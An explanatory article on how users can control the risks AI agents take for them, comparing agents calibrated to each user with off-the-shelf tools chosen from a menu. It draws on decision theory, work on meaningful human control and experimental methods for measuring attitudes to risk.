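# User control of AI agents' risky decisions, by calibration or by informed choice

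## AI agents and attitudes to risk

An AI agent is a computer system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step actions for a person, its user, with little supervision. It can book a trip, buy a television, move savings between funds or edit a company's files. Most of these actions have uncertain outcomes, so an agent has to take risks on its user's behalf, and two users who want the same things may want it to take different risks. Developers can give users control over this by fitting the agent to the user's own attitude to risk, or by offering several agents that take risks differently and letting the user pick one. Both approaches use terms from decision theory, the study of how people choose, and ought to choose, when outcomes are uncertain.

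### What a user hands over

Definitions of an AI agent vary. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) defines an agent as an AI that is "capable and permitted to undertake complex actions with little supervision". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition to decide which products to catalogue, requiring four properties. The system must make consequential decisions without continuous user input. It must pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into steps, which in practice meant using software tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things outside the conversation, and it must handle vague requests and unfamiliar tasks. The index includes thirty products.

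Unlike a chatbot, an agent can change things outside the conversation. If a chatbot recommends a risky investment, the user still decides whether to make it, whereas an agent can make the investment itself. *Delegating or Doing?*, a 2026 study of software in which people can either do an operation themselves or hand it to an agent, therefore treats any use of such an agent as delegation.

Consumer products already work this way. In December 2026 OpenAI extended its personal agents, called dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request. Subscribers in the United States can also approve purchases by their dots (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on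 Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

A user who delegates a task to an agent also delegates the risky decisions within it, even if the agent asks for approval at the last step. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a plane ticket. The agent can buy today or wait for the price to fall, and by the time it asks for approval, it has already decided whether to wait. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, observes that most decisions facing artificial agents involve risk, just as most human decisions do. A trading agent cannot foresee the market, and a self-driving car can only estimate where the objects around it will move.

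### Expected utility

The usual way to evaluate a bet starts from two ingredients. One is how much the person values each possible outcome, which decision theorists express as a number, its utility. The other is how probable each outcome is. The expected utility of an action A is the average of the utilities it could yield, with each one weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(A, S₁) + p(S₂)·u(A, S₂) + … + p(Sₙ)·u(A, Sₙ)

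Here S₁ to Sₙ are the ways the world might turn out, p is the probability of each, and u is the utility of doing A if the world turns out that way. Under expected utility theory, a decision-maker should take the action with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of how to pursue one's goals rationally, but lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to it.

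The theory matters for AI because it is part of engineers' ideal of a well-designed system. Thoma explains that the standard approach is to write the system's goals into an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes, and then program or train the system to maximise the expected score. A system that met this ideal would be risk-neutral about its goals, so it would rank a sure score of 5 equally with an even chance of 0 or 10.

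Three bets from Clatterbuck and colleagues show what an average leaves out. The payoffs are in units of utility, so the millionth unit is worth as much as the first.

| Bet | Possible outcomes | Chance of losing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fair coin: win 10 or lose 1 | 50% | 4.5 |
| B | Fair coin: win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001 | 50% | 4.5 |
| C | One winning ball in a million: win 5,499,999, otherwise lose 1 | 99.9999% | 4.5 |

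An expected utility maximiser has no reason to prefer any of these bets to the others, but almost everyone else would have a preference. Bet B brings an enormous loss half the time, and bet C is a near-certain small loss with a remote chance of a fortune. The bets differ in how their outcomes are spread around the average, and an attitude to risk is a way of caring about that spread. People can dislike this spread for several reasons, including distrust of the stated probabilities. Clatterbuck and colleagues focus on people who care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about securing the best, which is what "risk aversion" means from here on.

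### Nate and Kate

Their main example is a choice between a popular restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre one that does. Nate and Kate agree on the utility and probability of every outcome. Suppose both value dinner at the popular restaurant at 10, dinner at the mediocre one at 4 and no dinner at 0, and both put the chance of getting a table at the popular one at one half. The popular restaurant then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, compared with a certain 4 for the mediocre one. Nate tries the popular restaurant, while Kate books the mediocre one. If expected utility theory is a complete account of rational choice, Kate has made a mistake.

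The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which Kate has made none. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, adds a third ingredient to utilities and probabilities, a risk function r, which expresses how much weight a person gives to the better part of what might happen. The calculation begins with the worst outcome, which the person is sure to get at least. It then adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well:

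REU(A) = u₁ + r(P₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)·(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)·(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The outcomes run from worst (u₁) to best (uₙ), and Pᵢ is the probability of getting outcome i or something better. If r leaves every probability unchanged, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r squares the probabilities, possible gains get less weight, and the less likely gains have their weight reduced by a larger proportion. A person is risk-averse in this way if the exponent is above 1, and risk-seeking if it is between 0 and 1.

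If Kate squares her probabilities, the popular restaurant is worth 0 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 to her, against 4 for the safe one, so she chooses the safe one, even though she values both dinners the same as Nate does. She would need roughly a 63% chance of a table to prefer the popular restaurant, while Nate needs only 40%. An assistant booking for both of them could know their tastes and the odds exactly and still choose the wrong restaurant for Kate if it ignored her attitude to risk.

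The same squaring gives bet A a value of 1.75, bet C almost exactly −1 and bet B about −500,000, so a person with Kate's risk function would accept bet A and refuse the other two. Most real choices have more than two outcomes. Buchak's own example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up that might fail (utility 1, probability 0.2), do moderately well (4, 0.5), do very well (6, 0.29) or succeed amazingly (7, 0.01). Expected utility slightly favours the start-up, 4.01 to 4. Squaring the probabilities lowers the start-up's value to 3.10, and taking their square roots raises it to 4.88. Two people who assign the same utilities to these outcomes could therefore each be sure of their choice and still choose differently.

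### The rival view

Many economists would describe Kate differently. *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics* (O'Donoghue and Somerville 2018) describes the standard approach in economics, which attributes risk aversion to the utilities themselves: each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Thoma gives the example of someone who prefers a certain £100 to an even chance of £300. The gamble is worth £150 on average, but if going from nothing to £100 matters more to this person than going from £100 to £300, the certain sum has the higher expected utility. Perhaps Kate finds uncertainty stressful, and the stress lowers the utility of trying the popular restaurant, in which case no separate risk function is needed.

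One objection to this view comes from a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Offered $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most people take the certain million. Offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, most choose the chance of $5 million. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the first preference requires 0.11·u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10·u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no assignment of utilities to sums of money fits both. Buchak's rule allows both preferences. If $1 million has a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, squaring the probabilities gives the certain million a value of 1 and the gamble 0.99. In the second choice, it gives the chance of $1 million a value of 0.012 and the chance of $5 million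 0.02. Defenders of expected utility can answer that the same sum may have different utilities in different contexts, since winning nothing is worse for someone who turned down a certain million. This answer reconciles the theory with both preferences but makes utilities much harder to determine.

Another difficulty, shown by the economist Matthew Rabin, is that if diminishing marginal utility were the only reason people turned down small favourable bets, the same people would have to turn down absurdly good large ones. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt says this result strongly suggests that the shape of a utility curve cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion.

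For someone designing an agent, the most useful argument for keeping the ingredients apart is that an agent that combines them can mispredict a user's choice when the odds change. Clatterbuck and colleagues introduce a third diner, Tate, who is risk-neutral but dislikes the food at the popular restaurant. Tate and Kate both book the safe one. If the chance of a table at the popular restaurant rose to 90%, Kate, who still squares her probabilities, would want to go there (0.81 × 10 = 8.1, against 4), but Tate would not. An agent that had stored only a low score for the popular restaurant for each of them would wrongly predict that Kate still prefers the safe one.

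Buchak's formula is disputed. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, object that it can forbid a person who finds two options equally good from finding a random pick between them just as good. They also object that neither her theory nor expected utility theory lets people be relaxed about small stakes and careful about large ones. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise developers against treating any of these theories as the truth about users. Their argument needs only the weaker claim that tastes and probabilities, as people ordinarily describe them, do not determine which gamble a person wants taken, and the dinner example is enough to establish that.

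### Putting a price on caution

Economists have two measures of an attitude to risk that do not depend on which side is right in the dispute about utilities. A coin toss that pays $20 on heads and nothing on tails is worth $10 on average. The certainty equivalent of the toss is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as playing. The risk premium is the average payoff minus the certainty equivalent, which is what the person gives up, on average, to avoid the uncertainty. It is also the value of insurance to that person, as the textbook chapter *Risk Aversion* points out.

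A risk-neutral person has a certainty equivalent of $10 for the toss and a risk premium of zero. Kate values every dollar equally but squares probabilities, so her certainty equivalent is 0.5² × $20 = $5 and her premium is $5, half the average payoff. A risk-seeking person who instead takes the square root of probabilities has a certainty equivalent of about $14.14 and a negative premium.

The economists' approach can also produce Kate's answer. If the utility of a sum of money is its square root, the toss has an expected utility of about 2.24, which is the utility of a sure $5. Her answer alone therefore doesn't show which theory describes her. Her answer for a toss between $10 and $20 would, because the certainty equivalent of that toss is $12.50 under the squared-probability rule and about $14.57 under square-root utility. An agent therefore needs more than one certainty equivalent from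 its user to handle gambles it hasn't asked about. It can seldom safely assume that the user is risk-neutral, either, because most people in experiments are at least somewhat risk-averse.

### Two designs

Thoma drew an early version of the distinction between fitting an agent to its user and letting the user choose among agents. She asked whether artificial agents act as proxies for individual users or for the designers and regulators who control many agents at once, and noted that agents standing in for users should arguably have risk settings that each user can adjust. In a 2024 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, funded by a grant from OpenAI, Clatterbuck and colleagues developed the distinction into two designs. A *proxy agent* represents its user, much as an estate executor represents a client, and its developer calibrates it to take the risks that the user would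 take. An *off-the-shelf tool* is a means to a good result. Its developer sets or narrowly limits its attitude to risk, and the user makes an informed choice among tools with different risk profiles, helped by each tool's track record. Clatterbuck and colleagues model this choice on the short menu of cautious, moderate and aggressive portfolios that investment firms offer to ordinary savers. Kate's proxy agent would book the safe restaurant because it had information on how she weighs a chance of no dinner. With off-the-shelf tools, she would have to recognise the cautious one and pick it herself.

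## What it means for a user to control an agent's risk-taking

### Benefit, control and predictability

The idea that users should control the risks their agents take is part of a broader account of what makes a good AI assistant. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2024) count an assistant as aligned with its user if it benefits the user, at the user's request, in the way the user expects. Under the last condition, an assistant should avoid surprising its user with strategies she would have thought unlikely, even if her instructions allow them. Someone who asks an agent to find a cheap flight to a wedding doesn't expect it to wait for a last-minute fare the night before, although she never ruled that out.

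Clatterbuck and colleagues draw three aims from this definition: the agent's results should benefit the user, the user should control the agent, and the agent should be predictable. They interpret each aim differently for the two designs.

| Aim | Proxy agent | Off-the-shelf tool |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The agent gets results in the way the user would | The developer follows best practice and studies which strategies work |
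| Control | The developer calibrates the agent to the user | The user makes an informed choice among tools with different risk profiles |
| Predictability | The user knows herself, and the agent fits her closely | The user can consult the tool's track record |

Clatterbuck and colleagues write that proxy agents achieve control "via calibration to agent". Here "agent" means the human user, because decision theorists call anyone who makes choices an agent. The developer adjusts the AI system to fit the user.

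The two designs also differ in how much the user needs to know. She needs to know little about gambles or products to use a proxy agent, but the agent has to match her attitude to risk closely. An off-the-shelf tool can match it less closely, as long as she knows what she is choosing.

### The cautious saver

Gabriel and colleagues include benefit, request and expectation in a single definition. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that these aims can conflict, and their main example is a person saving for retirement. If she had the usual dislike of risk and controlled every investment, she would probably choose government bonds or fixed-term bank deposits over shares each time. She would then retire with much less than someone who had accepted some risk.

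Figures from the brokerage firm Charles Schwab illustrate how much caution can cost a saver. In a hypothetical calculation for 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grows to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio with 30% in shares and to $892,028 in an aggressive portfolio with 80% in shares. The largest loss was 14.0% for the conservative portfolio and 44.4% for the aggressive one. A proxy agent that exactly matched a cautious saver's preference for the conservative portfolio would give her full control, but she would end up with less than half the money she would have had in the aggressive one.

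Whether she has lost out depends on what counts as a benefit. If only the final sum matters, her control cost her about half a million dollars. If she also values never having watched nearly half her savings disappear, the conservative portfolio may have been better for her. She may also have conflicting wishes, such as avoiding a loss in any single year and avoiding the risk of being poor at seventy. An agent that is very cautious about one will be less cautious about the other, so to control it she needs to be able to tell it which matters more to her.

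Financial advisers usually deal with this conflict by limiting their clients' control and offering them packages that experts manage. Gabriel and colleagues worry that people who depend on an assistant that reliably does what is best for them may no longer be sure that they control their own lives. The saver could clearly get a better result with less control, though whether her caution ought to determine how she invests is a separate question.

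She could also get a good result without any control. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine an adviser who secretly stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on an extremely risky bet and wins, leaving the client slightly richer than a safe investment would have. They ask whether the client, who had no say in the bet, has lost anything he values. He has if he cares about how people treat his money, not just how much of it he has.

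### Why a match is not control

A user may not control an agent's risk-taking even when the agent takes the risks that she would have taken. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to choose between the lotteries in 13 pairs and to write instructions for an AI agent that would later choose for them. The participants then made their own choices in 13 new pairs. An agent with a participant's earlier choices predicted 74% of the later ones, and an agent with the written instructions predicted 71%. An agent with no information about the participant still predicted 65%, so an agent can often match a user's choices without any input from her.

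Most of the agreement therefore did not depend on the individual user. People's attitudes to risk overlap, and some questions have an answer almost anyone would give, for instance because one lottery pays far more on average. A developer could advertise a 65% match with each customer while selling them all the same agent.

The uninformed agent's risk-taking does not depend on the user. A user controls an agent's risk-taking to the extent that the agent would have taken different risks if she had wanted it to. Her wishes must have this effect through a channel she can use, such as a setting, a written instruction, a set of test choices or the selection of one agent over another. Control can fail because her wishes do not affect what she puts into the channel, or because what she puts in does not affect what the agent does.

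To say that a user controls an agent's risk-taking is to say that the agent would behave differently if the user's wishes or settings were different, so checking that its current choices suit the user is not enough. A tester has to change the wish or the setting and see whether the agent's behaviour follows. It need not follow on every decision. If Kate, the cautious diner, stopped squaring her probabilities and used an exponent of 1.5 instead, the popular restaurant would be worth about 3.5 to her, still less than the safe one's 4, and her agent should go on booking the safe one. The booking should change only below an exponent of about 1.32. But even at 1.5, her certainty equivalent for a coin toss that pays $20 or nothing would rise from $5 to about $7.07. A test of control therefore needs many gambles, including some close to the point where the user would change her mind.

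A user can also control an agent's risk-taking when it doesn't match her own. A saver who knows that she panics when prices fall might deliberately pick a riskier portfolio than she would put together herself. She still has control, because the agent managing it takes the risks she chose and would have taken others if she had chosen differently.

Clatterbuck and colleagues come close to this account when they discuss proxy agents. They suggest that an agent can represent its user only if there is a causal relationship between the user's properties and its own, and that calibration is a way to create one. Users also need this relationship to control off-the-shelf tools, but there it comes from the user's choice of tool.

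### Five cases

Suppose Kate's agent came from its developer with a fixed rule of squaring probabilities, which happens to be Kate's own rule. It always books the restaurant she would have booked. Nate, who is risk-neutral, uses the same product and gets the same cautious bookings, and Kate would still get them if she became bolder. She therefore has no control over the agent's risk-taking, even though it matches her preferences perfectly. Such lucky matches are probably common, because a moderately cautious agent will suit many people who had no influence on it.

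Now suppose the developer did calibrate the agent to Kate, but three years ago. Her exponent has since fallen to 1.2, so the popular restaurant is worth about 4.35 to her and she would rather try it. The agent still books the safe one because it follows her old preferences. How much control she has today depends on whether she can recalibrate it. If she could update it by answering questions for ten minutes, she has control that she hasn't used. If the developer offers no way to recalibrate it, she doesn't control its risk-taking today, though her earlier preferences still determine it.

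A third user picks an agent labelled "aggressive" because she thinks it will haggle hard over prices. The developer used the label to mean taking large gambles, and the agent takes them with her money. The channel works and the agent responds to it. Her selection caused the gambles, but her wishes about risk had no effect on what she selected. She would have picked "aggressive" even if she had wanted less risk. Someone who chose the aggressive Schwab portfolio for its 10.0% annual return, without noticing the 44.4% loss, would be in a similar position.

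It is less clear whether a user has control if she can't change the setting in the middle of a task. Say she tells a bold agent to buy a plane ticket within two weeks, and it decides to wait for a lower fare. After three days of watching the price swing, she would rather pay now. She had control when she set the task, which would be enough for a task that takes seconds. It isn't enough over two weeks, because the agent keeps making new decisions based on an attitude to risk that she no longer wants it to use. A stop button would help only a little, because it would end the gamble but leave her without a ticket, and she wanted a more cautious purchase.

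In the last case, the user understands the menu and picks "moderate", but the developer later changes how much risk a moderate agent takes and doesn't announce it, so she no longer gets what she selected. The same thing can happen with a proxy agent if the developer replaces the underlying model and the new one acts differently on the same user profile. Gabriel and colleagues would call the agent misaligned if the change served the developer at the user's expense, but the user loses control even if the change benefits her.

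Arguably, she lacked full control even before the developer changed anything. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, argue that exposing people to risk can wrong them when it puts their safety at someone else's discretion. They build on an old example from republican political theory, in which an enslaved person whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. A user is in a far milder version of the same position if her agent suits her only as long as the developer chooses to leave it alone. On the dependence account, she does have control until the change, since her selection still determines the risks, but that control is insecure. Both views support much the same remedy, which is to prevent the developer from altering a profile without the user's knowledge.

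### Meaningful human control

Philosophers developed a similar idea of control in debates about autonomous weapons. Many governments and scholars agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but there was no detailed theory of it. The usual proposal was to keep a person in or on the loop. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that this does not guarantee that the person is effective, particularly if the system works at a speed and scale that no human can follow. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) instead proposed two necessary conditions for such control, which they also applied to civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

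Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts about its surroundings, so that it would have behaved differently if the reasons had been different. They take the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and illustrate it with a tennis match. A viewer sees Roger Federer serving for the match in a Wimbledon final, turns off the television and concludes that Federer has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final. Federer does go on to win, so the viewer's belief is true. He doesn't know it, though, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost. Kate's lucky match with her agent has the same flaw, because the agent would have behaved the same way if her reasons had been different.

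Their other example is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which happened to be in the background of most wolf photographs. Calibration can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a proxy agent estimates a woman's attitude to risk from her past bookings, and she has always paid extra for refundable tickets because her employer requires it. The agent will match her preferences perfectly on business trips but be far too cautious when it books her first private holiday.

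The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

A proxy agent meets the tracking condition more easily, at least where the relevant reasons are the user's, because calibration is meant to make the agent's behaviour vary with them. The tracing condition is harder to meet. If software has inferred a user's attitude to risk from hundreds of choices, the developer may never have looked at that user's profile, and the user may be unable to describe it. An off-the-shelf tool meets the tracing condition more easily, since the developer chose its attitude to risk and can test it before release, so somebody can understand it. But tracking is harder, because a menu of three tools can't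 reflect the difference between Kate and someone slightly more cautious.

The comparison has limits, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require the relevant reasons to be the user's. The reasons may belong to designers, legislators or other people. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules rather than its driver's private interpretation of them. An agent that carried out its developer's policy on risk could therefore be under meaningful human control even if its user had no control over it. User control requires that the agent's risk-taking depend on the user's own wishes, and that she understand enough to express them.

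Their discussion of tracing also describes a failure that could easily recur when users choose agents from a menu. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one then both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use. Similarly, a developer may know that "moderate" can mean losing a third of one's savings but regard that risk as the customer's choice. The customer may accept that the choice is hers but believe that "moderate" excludes such a loss. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that users must check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must not make checking unduly difficult.

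### Does delegating mean giving up control?

Giving users control over an agent's risk-taking may seem to defeat the purpose of having an agent. People delegate decisions so that they don't have to make them, and someone who wants to control the risks of booking a flight can book it herself.

This objection treats control as making each decision, or at least being present when it is made. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject that view even for weapons. Some critics of autonomous weapons held that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Roorda replied that commanders can exercise sufficient control earlier, through the procedures for planning an operation and deciding where to use a weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require direct action close to the event, but doubt that existing procedures are enough,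 because commanders may not understand the weapons well enough to plan their use.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop the same idea for AI agents. Their example is a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour for her. If she approved each reply, she would lose the benefit of the agent, and if she only checked overall patterns from time to time, she would notice problems too late. They propose that she specify in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. She then inspects what it did and revises these instructions. This counts as oversight only if the agent's behaviour changes when the instructions change, which is the second link of the dependence account.

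Employers have long controlled human assistants in roughly this way, but Baum and colleagues point out that a human assistant picks up much of what an employer cares about from training and office life. The employer can also ask whether the assistant sees why something matters. Neither works reliably with an AI agent, so the user has to make more of her wishes explicit, including her attitudes to risk, which people usually leave unsaid. Few people, for example, have ever told a travel agent what chance of a missed connection they would accept to save $100.

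The objection is partly right. A user who delegates gives up control over particular decisions and may not be able to foresee them. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, accepts that people can lose control over a system, and knowledge of what it is doing, once it is running. She argues that they are still responsible for the harm because responsibility traces back to the decision to delegate. The person who delegated the task shares that responsibility with the people who designed and approved the system for it. If Porter is right, a user may have to answer for an agent whose risks she had no means of influencing, so her responsibility doesn't prove that she had control. But she can delegate and still control the policy behind the decisions, which sets how large a chance of loss the agent should accept for how large a gain.

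She may also believe that she has this control when she doesn't. Baum and colleagues concede that written instructions and inspection records can create an illusion of control. A slider that runs from "cautious" to "bold" could do the same if moving it hardly changed the agent's choices.

### Four questions for both designs

The dependence account leads to four questions that apply equally to a proxy agent and an off-the-shelf tool.

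An experiment in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) suggests that users can give agents a wide range of attitudes to risk. Agents built on the language model Llama-3.3-70B chose among nine places to look for food, where better rewards came with a higher risk of attack by a predator. Each agent had a written persona that described its attitude to risk. Across eight versions of the persona, the agents' measured appetite for risk rose in the intended order. The three versions kept for the main experiment scored 0.33 (averse), 0.70 (neutral) and 1.40 (risky). The experiment tested one model in one game, but it shows that a written description can change an agent's behaviour a lot. Developers may restrict the range available to users on purpose. For example, Schwab's menu has no portfolio made up entirely of shares or entirely of bonds, and the developer of a proxy agent may refuse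 to calibrate it to a reckless user.

Users also need to know how faithfully the agent follows the attitude they have set, both in each decision and over a series of them. The research leader's agent might have a good reason for every meeting it declines, but still turn away mostly students over a week, even though she thinks it important to see them. Risks can also add up unnoticed. A traveller might accept a 2% chance of missing a connection for a cheaper ticket. If her agent accepts the same chance on thirty independent trips, she has about a 45% chance of missing at least one connection, a risk she may never have agreed to.

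A user has to understand the setting, whether she chooses from a menu or delegates to a proxy agent. With a proxy, she has to judge whether it represents her well enough to be trusted with a task. Participants in Ellis and Huang's experiment were poor at this. They could hand their decisions either to the agent that had their past choices or to the one that had their written instructions. Excluding participants for whom the two agents did equally well, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not significantly different from guessing.

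Control also depends on whether the user can revise the setting and how soon a revision takes effect. Baum and colleagues require changes to reach the agent reliably and at the pace at which the user reviews its work. An agent fails this test if every correction requires full retraining, or if it is still acting on last month's instructions when the user checks whether this month's have worked. The user of an off-the-shelf tool can switch to another, which may be quick but limits her to the tools available. A proxy agent could in principle be adjusted to match exactly how much its user's attitude to risk has changed, provided that she notices the change and has a way to report it.

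## Measuring a user's attitude to risk

A developer can't fit an agent to its user without first measuring the user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues divide calibration into three steps: collecting data on a user's judgments or behaviour under uncertainty, fitting a model to the data, and using the model to choose actions the user will approve of. They expect most of the difficulty to come from the humans rather than the AI, so better AI might not remove it. Economists and psychologists have worked on the first step for decades, and their results suggest how closely a proxy agent could match a user's attitude to risk.

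### Stated, revealed and deep preferences

It isn't obvious which of a user's preferences about risk the agent should match. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish her stated preferences, which she reports, from her revealed preferences, which best explain what she does, and her deep preferences, which would best satisfy her deepest values and commitments.

Suppose a man tells his agent that he hates rushing and wants to reach the airport three hours before every flight. His phone records show that he usually arrives 75 minutes before, and that he missed two of his last forty flights. An agent following his stated preference would get him there three hours before each flight, and one following his revealed preference would get him there 75 minutes before. To follow his deep preferences, an agent would have to know what each flight means to him. If he cares most about weekends with his daughter,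 it might get him to the airport very early on Fridays and with little time to spare on Monday mornings, a pattern he has never asked for or followed himself.

The user may want the agent to follow his words because he thinks it can do better than he does. But people are often wrong about their own preferences, and "three hours" may just be what he thinks a sensible traveller would say. Deep preferences are the hardest to elicit, and Clatterbuck and colleagues set them aside. If a user's deep preferences differ from what he says and does, the developer would have to impose constraints that the agent does not learn from him. In practice, calibration relies on stated or revealed preferences, and the elicitation method largely determines which.

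### The price list

The best-known method in experimental economics comes from *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002). Participants made ten choices between a safer lottery that paid $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the larger prize was the same for both lotteries and rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last.

| Row | Chance of the larger prize | Average payoff, safer lottery | Average payoff, riskier lottery |
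|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

A risk-neutral person chooses the safer lottery four times and then switches. A risk-averse person switches later. Everyone should switch by the last row, where the choice is between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85.

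Consider a user who makes six safe choices. In row 6 she gives up 51 cents on average for the safer lottery, but in row 7 she won't give up 85 cents. To turn this into a number, Holt and Laury use a formula with *constant relative risk aversion*, under which multiplying every prize by the same factor changes none of a person's choices:

u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

Here x is a sum of money and r is the coefficient of risk aversion, which is unrelated to Buchak's risk function. The coefficient is zero for a risk-neutral person, positive for a risk-averse one and negative for a risk-seeking one. Someone with an r of about 0.41 would find the two lotteries in row 6 equally good, and someone with an r of about 0.68 would find those in row 7 equally good. The user switched between these rows, so her r lies between about 0.41 and 0.68.

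Her agent can now work out what she would accept in place of a gamble that she has never seen. Take a coin toss that pays $100 or $10, with an average of $55. Her certainty equivalent, CE, is the sum whose utility equals the expected utility of the toss:

CE^(1−r) = 0.5 × 100^(1−r) + 0.5 × 10^(1−r)

This gives $45.52 if r is 0.41 and $38.91 if r is 0.68. The agent should therefore accept a sure $46 for her and refuse a sure $38, but it can't tell whether she would want a sure $42. For a coin toss that pays $20 or nothing, the same six choices imply a certainty equivalent anywhere from $2.29 to $6.18, a wide range for a gamble worth $10 on average.

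The answer also depends on which formula the agent assumes. Kate, the cautious diner, values every dollar equally and squares her probabilities, and she too would make exactly six safe choices. But her certainty equivalent for the toss between $100 and $10 is 10 + 0.5² × 90 = $32.50, which is below the entire range that constant relative risk aversion allows for six safe choices. An agent that assumed this formula would refuse a sure $35 that Kate would take.

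Some people's answers don't fit any such formula. When Holt and Laury first gave the small-stakes list to 212 people, 28 of them went back to the safer lottery at least once after choosing the riskier one. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that long lists are tiring, and that the order and range of the rows may influence answers. They suggest letting users mark their switching point with a slider, and replacing money with outcomes from the agent's work. An AI travel agent could offer one itinerary with a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16, and another with a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so the user's choice shows how she feels about the spread. The agent could then change the figures until she switched.

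### Quicker questions and indirect evidence

Random pairs of lotteries are easier for users to understand than a price list, but the answers have no single switching point, so the developer needs a statistical model to estimate the user's attitude to risk. An algorithm can shorten the process by choosing each new pair based on the earlier answers.

A user can also make one choice from an ordered set of options. In *Individual risk attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) asked survey respondents to imagine having €100,000 and decide how much to put into an asset equally likely to double or halve in value. The asset gains 25% on average, so a risk-neutral person would invest everything. The question takes seconds to answer, but it covers only one kind of gamble.

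Dohmen and colleagues' main question asks people to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0, "not at all willing", to 10, "very willing", without mentioning a gamble. In 2004, 22,019 adults answered it in a representative German survey. The average answer was 4.42 and the most common was 5. To check whether such ratings reflect behaviour, interviewers visited another 450 people at home and asked them the same question. More than twenty minutes later, these people chose repeatedly between a coin toss for €300 or nothing and a sure sum that rose from zero to €190. They had a one-in-seven chance of receiving the result of one of their choices. The sum at which a person switched to the sure payment is roughly her certainty equivalent, and 78% switched below the toss's average of €150. People who had given themselves higher ratings tended to hold out for larger sums, even after the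 researchers controlled for age, sex, height and many other characteristics.

An agent that invests for a user could infer her attitude to risk without asking questions, by studying her history in a trading app, which records the same kind of decisions it will make for her. But the record may not show why she chose a share or which others she considered, and Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that an agent may infer a preference over options she never looked at. They suggest asking her afterwards how satisfied she was with a trade. An agent without such records could ask how early she usually gets to the airport and how often she misses flights, although people misremember such things and tend to present themselves favourably.

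For a new user, the developer could start from population averages, but these are poor predictors of an individual's attitude to risk. In the German survey, women rated their willingness to take risks about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than men did, but sex, age and height together explained only 12% of the variation in answers. Adding income, wealth, education and many other characteristics raised this to 17%. The direction of such effects is also easy to get wrong. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite Dohmen's team for the claim that tall people and people with highly educated parents tend to be more risk-averse, but Dohmen's team found the opposite. Clatterbuck and colleagues also object that a default based on a user's group may amount to stereotyping her.

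### Real money and larger stakes

An agent that asks its user about hypothetical gambles may overestimate her willingness to take risks. In Holt and Laury's experiment, 66% of participants were risk-averse when the prizes were small and real. When the prizes were twenty times larger, 81% were risk-averse with real money but only 56% with hypothetical money. Of the 93 people who faced both versions of the larger prizes, 44 were more cautious with real money, 7 were less cautious, and 42 chose the safer lottery equally often in both. In the sessions with the largest prizes, where the riskier lottery paid $346.50 or $9, people chose the safer lottery an average of 7.2 times with real money and 5.3 times with hypothetical money.

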